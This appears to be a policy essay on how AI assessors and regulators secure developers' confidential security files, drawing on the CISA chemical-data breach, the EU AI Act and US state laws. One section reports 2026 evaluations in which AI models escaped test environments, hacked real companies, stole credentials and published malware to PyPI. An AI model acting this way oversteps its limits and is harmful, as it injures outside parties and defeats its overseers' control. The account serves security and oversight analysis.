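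The usual remedy is to keep the keys on a separate machine. An assessor of AI developers could encrypt each report with a different key, then encrypt those keys with a master key that never leaves a dedicated hardware device. To open a report, the assessor's server would send that report's encrypted key to the device. The device would check who made the request, record it and send back the decrypted key for that report only.

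A thief who copied everything on the server would then get only scrambled files and locked keys. An intruder who controlled the running server could still request reports one at a time, but each request would leave a record on a machine the intruder didn't control, and the device could refuse to unlock more than a few reports a day.

The developer could instead hold the key to its own assessment. This would protect the findings from a break-in at the assessor. However, the assessor would need the developer's permission to read its own work, which would be a problem if the two disagreed about what the assessment found.

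### Records that outlived the program

Congress let the legal authority for the chemical program expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. CISA could no longer inspect plants, enforce their security plans or require them to submit anything. When the intruder broke in six months later, CSAT was still connected to the network and held submissions dating back to June 2007.

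CISA does not seem to have explained publicly why it still had the data. One likely reason is that it expected the program to return, which was reasonable after a vote of 409 to 1. In its notice about the lapse, it promised to follow up with facilities if Congress renewed the program. ALL4's *CFATS Update* (2024) reports that DHS and industry groups were still pushing for renewal a year later, although an attempt in June 2024 never reached the House floor.

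Another likely reason is that federal agencies can only destroy records they no longer need under disposal schedules approved by the National Archives. The National Archives has had a schedule for CSAT since 2007.

Neither reason required CISA to keep the data online. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974* (2014), the notice about the vetting records, gives their purpose as identifying people on the terrorist watchlist who had or wanted access to restricted areas of high-risk plants. CISA stopped doing this in July 2023, and the plants could no longer log in. It could have moved everything to offline storage that month with little downside, and the intruder in January 2024 would have found no data behind the Ivanti device. If Congress had later revived the program, CISA might have needed a few weeks to restore the system.

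CISA continued to use some information from the program. Its officials told GAO that the data had informed a draft assessment of risks to the chemical industry, which they completed in February 2025. For that purpose, they could have kept totals, such as the number of enforcement actions and the types of plant in each area, without keeping every plant's security plan accessible from the network. Other assessors that want to learn from their past work can do the same.

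Some of the exposed data was more than ten years old, but the layout of a chemical plant may hardly change in that time.

An AI assessor will face a small version of this problem whenever a contract ends or a grant runs out. Whatever the law may require, a deletion date is easiest to agree on before the work starts, when nobody has anything to hide and the people who know what the files contain have not yet left. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 at the end of September 2024 to 52 a year later. When an assessment closes, the assessor could move the findings offline, keep them until the developer has confirmed its repairs, and then destroy the encryption key. This makes every backup unreadable at once, unless someone has left stray copies of the key, as CISA had.

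It is unclear what has become of the chemical data. GAO wanted to analyze the program's records of inspections and violations for its 2026 report, but found that CISA no longer kept them in a readily accessible format. GAO also judged them too unreliable to use because CISA was no longer ensuring their quality. CISA has not necessarily deleted them, and GAO did not report what had happened to the security plans or the vetting records. Any records that survive may still be of considerable use to a thief, even if the agency has little use for them.

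### Who heard about it, and when

The Record broke the news of the intrusion in March 2024, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to the outlet's article *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. On March 25, 59 days after CISA isolated CSAT, DHS determined that the breach was a "major incident", and it notified Congress four days later. CISA wrote to the plants on June 20, nearly five months after the intrusion. Easterly told Grassley that the agency had also briefed industry bodies, but she gave no dates.

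As at the OCC, the deadline for telling Congress started only once the agency had decided how serious the breach was. DHS based that decision on the personal data in CSAT. An AI regulator's findings might contain very little personal data, so a breach that exposed every developer's weaknesses could still count as minor under a similar test.

Companies had submitted personal details of 506,191 people to CSAT for vetting. DHS told Congress that every record contained a full name and date of birth, and nearly all included gender, but fewer than half included citizenship. Less than 1% contained other details. The records hold much less information than the forms that applicants for security clearances fill in, but together they list people who could get close to dangerous chemicals.

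CISA had never collected addresses for most of these people, which left less for an intruder to take but meant the agency could not warn them directly. It asked the companies to pass on the warning or to supply contact details so that CISA could do so, and stressed that both were voluntary. For an assessor, collecting less would usually be a good trade, because the developer can warn its own staff. But the assessor needs at least one current contact at each client. Some of CISA's emails about the webinar bounced because the recipients had changed jobs.

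The letter didn't give the plants much to act on. It was addressed to any company that "may have submitted" documents since 2007 and didn't list what CISA held on each one, although CISA knew what each plant had sent and could presumably have told it. The letter advised companies to address vulnerabilities according to their normal procedures. Murray said in the webinar that each company would have to decide for itself how worried to be, which is hard to do without knowing which version of its plan was in the system.

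WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to water utilities, advised anyone who got a call about the breach to call CISA back to check it was real, because phone scammers had recently been impersonating the agency's employees. An assessor's clients would need a similar way to verify a warning, since a spy could pose as the assessor and ask for "updated" network diagrams.

### Grassley's complaints

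Grassley (2024) wrote to Easterly on July 3 that CISA appeared not to have taken adequate steps to protect its own systems, and asked nine questions. She answered on August 1. The following March, Grassley complained to her successor that CISA had not answered four of the questions and had only partly answered three. CISA still hadn't given him a complete list of the affected systems and organizations, told him who was responsible, or explained what it was doing to prevent another attack. He also objected that the agency couldn't say whether anyone had taken or misused the data on the 506,191 people.

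He was right that CISA had disclosed too little, but his last complaint was about logging, since the agency could not disclose what its system had failed to record. His request for a full list of the affected facilities was risky because it would have put the names of the country's high-risk chemical plants in a Senate office's files, where they could also be stolen. CISA could have offered to let his staff read the list on its premises.

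Outsiders know about the poor logging and misplaced keys largely because Grassley published the notice, which DHS had marked "for official use only". An intruder might also have learned something from it, but CSAT had been offline for more than a year by then.

In that notice, which Easterly sent with her reply, DHS also suggested that much of the information about the plants might be publicly available. This is plausible for some basic facts in the surveys, such as which chemicals a plant uses, but much less so for a plant's analysis of its own weak points or its plans to fix them. The government treated this kind of material as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information and gave access only to authorized users.

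The notice came from DHS's privacy office, which may explain why it covered the plants so briefly. The office rated the risk of harm to the people in the database as "moderate". Grassley took this as a rating of the overall threat, but neither DHS nor CISA seems to have published an estimate of the danger to the plants.

By 2026, the plants had also lost the vetting of their staff. CISA officials and the companies that GAO interviewed called this loss the most serious security problem since the program ended, although the vetting had found only 13 people on the terrorist watchlist among the roughly 500,000 checked. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to have their staff checked voluntarily. DHS refused in August 2026, partly because the personal information it would have to collect would be difficult to protect, but it did not mention the intrusion.

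## Failures around AI assessors in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests built by one firm, Irregular. The models had instructions to hack imaginary companies, but a setup error gave them access to the internet. This was not espionage, and nobody has reported the theft of a developer's secrets. But a mistake at one assessor affected four developers, and a break-in there could also affect all four.

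### How the tests reached real companies

Irregular is a three-year-old Israeli startup that was valued at $450 million in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026). Developers hire it to test how well a new model can hack before its release. In a typical test, the model has to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The developers turn off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the model can do.

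In its prompts, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

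In another incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which checked new packages for malware. Claude stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. An assessor that opens suspicious files should do so on a machine that holds no credentials that work on other systems.

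In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January, so some of Irregular's tests had an open internet connection about six months before anyone noticed. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had corrected the settings the same day, presumably the day it learned of the problem (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

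### Seven weeks of announcements

Anthropic, a client of Irregular, found the error before Irregular did. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says this was separate from the incidents at Irregular, though The Next Web counted it among them. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search and stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, had found three incidents by July 24, and told Irregular on July 27.

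OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on July 29. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

| Developer | How it found out | When it told the public | What its models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, July 23 and 24 | July 30, with a fourth incident in September | Broke into three companies, and into others in the fourth incident |
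| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | Exploited one real website and used credentials found there |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | August 6 | Broke into one outside service |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | September 18 | Broke into three companies' systems in May |

Irregular warned OpenAI two days after it heard from Anthropic, while the OCC took 61 days to write to its banks. One advantage of a shared assessor is that when one client finds a flaw, the assessor can check whether its other clients have it too.

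The public found out much more slowly. Martin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. An assessor has good reason to let its clients speak for themselves, but Irregular could have said that other clients were affected without naming them.

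### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted on August 14, attributes most of the problems to internet access controls. The firm normally checks that a fictional company name does not belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known website.

The post traces all the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had written two weeks earlier that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Both accounts could be partly right if the open connection was the problem the incidents shared, but there would still have been more than one scenario.

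Irregular also explained the timing of its post in two different ways. At the top, it says it waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but further down it says the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second explanation is more plausible, because Google did not confirm its incident for another five weeks.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized the post in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one, and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post did not give dates, the total number of incidents or the names of those responsible for the repairs. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses". The article also faulted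 Irregular for not saying whether the outside victims had been notified. That seems unfair, since at least the current version of the post says twice that they had been.

The most important sentence in the post for the developers is that Irregular had no evidence of anyone breaching customers' systems or leaking their data. Woodward thought this was probably true but potentially misleading, because the companies that the models attacked had lost data but were not customers. As with CISA's similar assurance to the chemical plants, the value of Irregular's statement depends on whether the logs would have shown a breach or leak.

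Irregular's logs are unusually hard to read. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't help much, because it flags nearly everything a model does in a hacking test. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said Irregular should have solved this before it offered the service.

The same difficulty would help a spy, because an intruder in a test network would look like one more test and the staff would be used to ignoring alarms. An assessor should therefore keep its clients' files on a separate network where no attacks are expected, so that even one alarm would be reason to investigate.

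Experts disagreed about how far to blame the firm. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Next Web that cutting off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests AI models, was more sympathetic and thought the field probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt's argument is stronger here because these models did not have to defeat any barrier. Fredrikson's point applies better to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out through a zero-day.

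Time pressure may have contributed. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* reports that Irregular typically completes thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a new model, down from weeks. An assessor in such a hurry will be tempted to skip checks on its own security, which clients don't see.

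The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, had an incident that summer too. It had deliberately given models internet access without clearly telling them how they could use it, and the models took 19 actions on the internet that the institute had not approved. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, so it detected its problem faster than Irregular but took longer to report it.

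Two of the 19 actions involved OpenAI's model. OpenAI says that in one of them, its model reused a login token that another developer's model had left exposed online. This seems to have caused no harm, but a shared assessor had created a link between two competitors that neither had asked for.

### What Irregular may hold

It is not publicly known whether Irregular has ever examined how a particular developer guards its weights. Its staff know the subject. Lahav co-wrote RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and in 2025 the firm, then called Pattern Labs, published a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a model inside protected hardware so that even someone with access to the machine can't read the weights or the users' data. But writing about defenses in general doesn't require knowing any developer's secrets.

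Irregular's August post describes testing what models can do, which doesn't require access to the weights. Axios reports that testers often reach a model through a shared, rate-limited connection, while the weights stay with the developer. Anthropic says its own tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

Irregular probably still holds information a spy would want. It will have transcripts of unreleased models at work, including successful attacks, and it will know roughly which models are coming and how capable they are. Most of this becomes less valuable once the developer releases the model.

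An assessor may also have working logins to unreleased models that run without their safeguards against hacking. In September, Anthropic said that it had set requirements for outside partners that run such models, so some partners evidently do. Someone who stole one of those logins could use the model to attack other targets, possibly including its developer.

If Irregular also has findings on weight security, a thief would gain far more from them than from the transcripts. The developers could clarify this by saying which firms have assessed their weight security. But that would tell a spy service which firms to target, so they may be right to keep quiet.

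### The arithmetic of a shared assessor

A developer that gives an assessor a copy of a file on its defenses raises the risk that the file will be stolen. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the developer and the assessor each have an independent 5% chance of having their copy stolen in a given year. The chance that neither copy is stolen is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the developer's risk rises from 5% to 9.75%, whether or not the assessor has other clients.

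The chance that all four developers lose their files in the same year depends on whether they share an assessor. Without any assessor, four separate thefts would have to succeed, which has a chance of 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If each developer has its own assessor, the chance is 0.0975⁴, or about 9 in 100,000. If they all share one, a single theft from it is enough, and the chance is about 5%.

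| Chance in one year that thieves get the files of | No assessor | Four separate assessors | One shared assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any particular developer | 5% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| At least one developer | 19% | 34% | 23% |
| All four developers | 0.0006% | 0.009% | 5% |

A year with at least one theft is less likely when developers share an assessor, because thieves have five organizations to steal from instead of eight. The average number of developers affected per year is 0.39 either way. Sharing therefore leads to fewer years with a theft, but some of those years are much worse because more developers are affected at once.

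Whether that is a good trade depends on what the thief needs. A spy service that wants one top model needs only one developer's weights, so the middle row matters most and sharing looks better. But a service that holds all four files can attack the weakest developer first and try the other three if that fails. Governments could also no longer assume that any developer's defenses were still secret. The 5% in the bottom row therefore seems more worrying, although the middle row favors sharing.

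These figures assume that one theft doesn't make another more likely. But many organizations use the same software, and a campaign like the one through SolarWinds can reach a lot of them at once. Suppose that one year in 50 brings a campaign that gives every organization an 80% chance of a theft, and that the chance in other years is about 3.5%, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance that all four developers lose their files despite having separate assessors then rises from 9 in 100,000 to about 1.7%. With a shared assessor, the chance hardly changes, at 5.2%. Separate assessors still make it less likely that all four lose their files, but by a factor of three rather than more than 500.

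One theft can also lead to the next, for example if the assessor's files contain a working password for the developer.

The example also assumes the same 5% yearly risk for every organization. A shared assessor's risk may be higher because it is a more attractive target, but four clients can pay for better security than one. If they cut the assessor's risk to 1%, each developer's total risk would fall to about 6%. Even so, the shared assessor would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 12,000 to make losing all four files as unlikely as it is with four independent assessors, and no organization can credibly promise that against a top state.

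Four separate assessors may not be available. 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, quotes startup executive Sandeep Bhimireddy as saying that Irregular was one of few organizations with the skills for this work. He also named the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research.

A shared assessor can work like several separate ones through compartmentalization, which means dividing its information so that no one person has access to all of it. Each client would get its own staff, storage and encryption key, so a thief with one employee's password would see only one client's file. This doesn't protect against a mistake in something that all the clients share, such as the test setup at Irregular.

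### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR also works for more than one developer. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR wide access to transcripts, and permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

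OpenAI was involved in a public dispute over what its staff could share. Around the start of October 2026, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 9, it said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and did not specify what the information was or who had received it.

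The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", denied being the source of a leak to the press, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He said on X that although talking to METR was his job, OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he did it, and had given no details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

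Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the policy and the messages. Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it, because a team's habits are often looser than the company's written rules, and an employee can follow those habits and still break the rules. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also answered the letter in an internal memo, so the company evidently thought its remaining staff needed an explanation.

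There is no public evidence that a foreign government obtained anything as a result, or that the material covered how model weights are protected. But an investigation into how models escaped a test environment could easily produce notes on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security.

### Sharing outside the official channel

An official channel between a developer and an assessor usually has named contacts, an agreed list of documents and a place to store them. An unofficial one can start without anyone intending harm, when one of those contacts answers a quick question by text message, forwards a draft or explains something over coffee.

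This is very likely because the field is small. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. People with careers like these have friends at the organizations that assess their employer.

Informal conversations also improve assessments. A developer's engineer can tell an assessor in two minutes which of 300 documents is out of date. The three researchers argue in their letter that people close to the risks must be able to work with outsiders in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways". Their argument is strong, especially if an answer takes two weeks to approve through the official route.

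If intruders get into an assessor's document store, the assessor can look up what it held on each client and warn the clients affected. It can't do this for a description of the developer's network in an employee's private messages, because neither the assessor nor the developer has a record of it. The OCC could search its own mail system for what the intruders had read, but a chat app on an employee's personal phone may leave nothing to search.

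Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing. This reduces the damage but depends on one person's judgment about what is sensitive, and that person may not know what other files a thief would find at the assessor. RUSI, a British defense think tank, has proposed security controls for assessors, but these can't protect messages that an assessor's managers don't know about.

Strict punishment may not solve the problem either. Some employees will tell assessors less, and the assessments will get worse. Others will switch to disappearing messages, which leave even less of a record. A developer would probably do better to make the official channel as quick as the unofficial one. It could set up a chat system on its own servers that keeps a copy of everything, give accounts to the assessor's staff, and let its employees answer ordinary questions there without asking permission. It could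 also keep a short list of things that nobody may post, such as unpatched flaws and the names of people who can copy the weights.

Assessors would also need a rule for material they receive informally. They depend on access that developers give voluntarily and, as a former METR researcher told Axios, they have to stay on the companies' good side. If thieves stole messages that a developer's employee had sent an assessor without authorization, the assessor would have to warn the developer, and the warning might reveal who the employee was. Assessors should tell potential sources in advance that they will give such warnings, even if some sources then decide to say nothing.

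## What the law lets AI regulators collect and how they must guard it

Irregular and METR see only what developers agree to show them. A regulator can fine a developer that refuses to hand over information, and a developer that loses confidence in the regulator's security can't simply end the arrangement. The European Union's AI Act probably gives a regulator the strongest powers of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act's rules on advanced models through its AI Office, so the safety of what developers hand over depends on the Commission's networks.

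### What the AI Office can demand

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products built on them. For models, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents that developers already have to prepare, and anything else it needs to check compliance. Article 55 of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires developers of the most capable models to secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can therefore ask how a developer protects its weights and which protections don't work yet. It has to state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

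If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API (a connection for sending requests to the model) or by other technical means, including source code. An evaluation could reveal a lot about what the model can do but little about who has physical access to the servers, so most of what the AI Office learns about weight security will probably come from documents the developer wrote.

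The Commission could start using these powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties on developers began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Six days earlier, the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had given the AI Office much more intrusive powers over products. With some exceptions, the AI Office now supervises any AI system made by the company that developed its underlying model, or by another company in the same group. That should cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

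| Power of the AI Office | Over models (Articles 91 and 92) | Over products (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Yes | Yes, by simple request or binding decision |
| Examine the technology | Yes, by API or other means, including source code | Yes, and it can order the company to explain the system |
| Enter the company's premises | Neither article mentions it | Yes, within the EU |
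| Copy records during a visit | Neither article mentions it | Yes, in any form |
| Use outside experts | Yes | Yes |

The amended act lets the AI Office use what it collects for any purpose within the act, which seems to include checking how a developer protects its models. An official who visits a Dublin office to investigate a chatbot might therefore have reason to copy the security plan for the model's weights, even though the duty to protect weights belongs to the rules on models. The chatbot and the model may also run on the same servers. American developers get more protection from their location, because the inspectors can't enter a data center in Texas, although the amended act also allows remote inspections.

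### What developers report without being asked

Most leading developers already tell the AI Office how they protect their model weights, because they have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories to the code send the AI Office a Model Report before they release a model, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). In the report's security section, the developer states its "Security Goal", meaning the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, and describes its measures for achieving it. These include protection for unreleased weights and measures against disloyal insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code covers physical infrastructure as well as the model,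 throughout the model's life.

The code also has developers report how far their measures match recognized guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights. A developer could answer by naming the RAND level it thinks it has reached. A spy service would learn about as much from that as from the ratings that leaked in December, but it could learn much more from the explanations of exceptions. The code lists particular protections, such as encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every device that holds them, and a developer that leaves one out has to explain what it does instead. A thief who collected these explanations would know which of the listed protections each developer lacks.

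A signatory can publish a summarized report that leaves out details that would weaken its defenses, but the AI Office gets the full version unless national security law requires redactions. Even the full version need not describe vulnerabilities in as much detail as a red team's notes. METR (2025) published a free template for a developer's safety and security framework, with separate sections on security measures and on the contents of model reports. A developer could truthfully fill in such a template with sentences like "we restrict access to weights to authorized staff", which would hardly help an attacker.

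The full reports are confidential, so it is hard to tell how specific they are in practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. If the AI Office accepts vague reports, a breach would expose little, but the office would also lack the information it needs to judge a developer's security. It can request more information under Article 91, and the developers' answers would be the most valuable documents for spies to steal.

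### Testing Article 78 on a file with known gaps

Suppose the AI Office sends such a request, and a developer replies with a 60-page file. The file lists the two data centers that hold the developer's unreleased weights and the 18 people who can copy them. The developer also admits that its alarm for unusually large transfers doesn't cover the machines used to test new models, and that fixing this will take nine months.

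*Article 78* of the act, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation" to keep this file confidential. That wording covers outside experts and probably a contractor who runs the server. The article protects trade secrets and source code, among other things, and the alarm gap would surely count as confidential business information.

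The article also tells authorities to request only what is strictly necessary. The developer could use this to object to naming the 18 people, because the AI Office can judge whether 18 is too many without knowing who they are. The developer would have more trouble withholding information about the alarm gap, which bears directly on whether it is meeting its duty.

Article 78 does not limit how many officials may read the file or require them to hold a security clearance. The act sets stricter rules for some AI systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop themselves. The technical documents for those systems must stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with a suitable clearance may see them. The act does not extend these protections to a developer's plans for guarding its most valuable model, although the Commission could choose to apply them.

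Outside experts could see the file too. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may appoint them, including members of the act's scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. It has since issued implementing rules for such evaluations. The panel can also prompt the Commission to request information under Article 91 that the panel needs for its own work. The act requires these experts to have expertise, be independent of developers, and be able to work carefully and objectively, but its criteria do not cover the security of their computers. One of the two groups that reportedly broke into EMA got in through a German university.

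Everyone involved has a duty of confidentiality, but the duties to secure and delete data apply to authorities. If the Commission wants a professor to encrypt the file and destroy it after the evaluation, it should put that in the professor's contract.

The amended act could spread some findings further, because when the AI Office appoints outside experts or auditors to monitor a product, it must share the resulting information with the relevant national authorities. The imaginary file concerns a model, so this rule doesn't apply to it. But if auditors examining the developer's chatbot noticed the same alarm gap, their description of it could reach authorities in several countries. If the AI Office and five national authorities each held a copy, and each had an independent 5% chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 26%.

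The last paragraph of *Article 78* also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, provided that an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. It does not mention asking the developer first. There are good reasons to share some findings, for instance if an American regulator is investigating the same flaw, but that regulator would usually need only a description of the flaw, not the rest of the file.

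### How long the AI Office may keep the file

*Article 78 Confidentiality*, as published by SpringLex, requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the task they collected it for. This is a better rule than the one that left chemical plants' security plans online after the US program had lapsed. But the article sets no maximum retention period, and the AI Office will usually decide whether it still needs the data.

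The AI Office will often have a reason to keep the file. It may want to check next year that the developer has made the repair, or need evidence if it decides to impose a fine. For products, the amended act gives it five years to take action, and for a continuing violation that period starts only when the violation ends. If similar reasoning applied to the alarm gap and the developer closed it in August 2027, the AI Office might keep the evidence until August 2032.

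By then the gap would be out of date, but the location of the data centers and most of the 18 names might still be accurate. The duty to delete covers data, so the AI Office could delete those parts once they had served their purpose and keep its conclusion about the alarm. Its staff would have to go through the file to do this while also investigating other developers. The amended act requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and some of those should pay for people to clear out old files.

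The AI Office can also order a company to retain documents about a product. This is usually safer than collecting them, since it preserves the evidence without creating another copy in Brussels.

### Who would hear about a leak

Article 78 doesn't require the AI Office to notify the developer if somebody steals the file. Other EU laws require some notifications. Under the cybersecurity rules for EU institutions, the Commission must give CERT-EU, the institutions' computer emergency team, an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. If the theft puts people at risk by exposing personal data, the Commission must also tell the EU's data protection supervisor within 72 hours, and the people themselves if the risk is high.

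So these deadlines might require a warning to the 18 named employees, but they don't clearly require one to the developer about its faulty alarm. The Commission would presumably warn the developer anyway, since it would have good reasons to, including the possibility of a lawsuit. But the OCC and CISA also had good reasons to warn companies and still took months.

Developers face stricter obligations. If a signatory of the code learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, such as the theft of its weights, it has five days to report the breach to the AI Office. The AI Office could reasonably promise to warn developers at least as quickly when their files are at risk. This wouldn't need a new law, because Article 91 already allows a "structured dialogue" with the developer before a request. There, the two sides could agree on whom to call after a leak and how the developer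 can check that the call is real.

### What California and New York collect

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives the state much less security detail. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact details to protect their cybersecurity but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services has no general right to demand that text, so it mostly sees the published version.

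It does receive confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, as well as reports of critical safety incidents. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might have nothing to report under that heading if a foreign intelligence service quietly stole its weights.

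SB 53 exempts the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect the summaries from unauthorized access and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. This requirement is brief, but it protects a short summary more explicitly than the EU protects a developer's file, which contains a detailed account of weight security. Article 78 has no need-to-know rule for that file.

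The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol almost unredacted, including its protections against sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the basis of agreed changes that brought it close to California's model, in which developers publish a framework. The law is due to take effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

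New York's general freedom-of-information law gives developers some protection from public disclosure. It lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as records whose release would endanger the security of computer systems at the agency or at a company that shared information with it. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must follow the security policy for all state agencies and can write further rules. The department already imposes demanding cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers, and applying them to its own AI files from the start could save it work.

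Both states have therefore avoided much of the danger by collecting little, but as a result neither can say much about whether a developer's weights are safe.

### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can't compel developers to give them anything, so they rely on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not describe how CAISI would store what it received. In 2025, the British government published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that describe the cooperation in general terms and aren't legally binding.

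Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given the two institutes details of its safeguards against misuse, including documented vulnerabilities. An attacker could use these vulnerabilities to get a model to answer dangerous questions, though not to steal its weights.

Both institutes come under general laws on official secrecy and public records. A US official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorization can go to prison, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. British law has similar exemptions for information given in confidence, commercial interests and national security. These laws mostly cover what officials may disclose, so they are little evidence of how well either institute would keep out an intruder.

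Some signs are mildly encouraging. CAISI belongs to NIST, which writes many of the security standards that other federal agencies follow. The British institute contained its July 2026 incident quickly, although that involved test systems rather than the place where it keeps developers' documents. Both institutes could be more open while giving spies almost nothing useful. They could say whether staff need clearances to read developers' findings, how soon they delete those findings, and how quickly they would report a theft.

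### The Commission's own breach

The European Commission itself had a serious security incident in autumn 2026. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Commission first detected incidents involving its databases on October 22. The attackers targeted its internal human-resources systems, according to Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *EU Commission faces major data breach fears after cyberattack* cites a Politico report that systems for payslips, working time and medical reimbursements went offline during a disruption of around ten days.

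Arghire (2026) reported in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* that on November 20 the Commission had no evidence of a data breach. Three days later, it announced that names and email addresses had leaked from EU Academy, its website offering courses to the public. A spokesman would not say how many people were affected or whether the Commission had the attack under control.

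The two statements don't contradict each other, since investigators could have learned more between them. But EU Academy users got their warning 32 days after the Commission first noticed the incidents. A developer in their position would have lost a month it could have used to fix its security. Even the Commission's employees felt left out, according to Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026).

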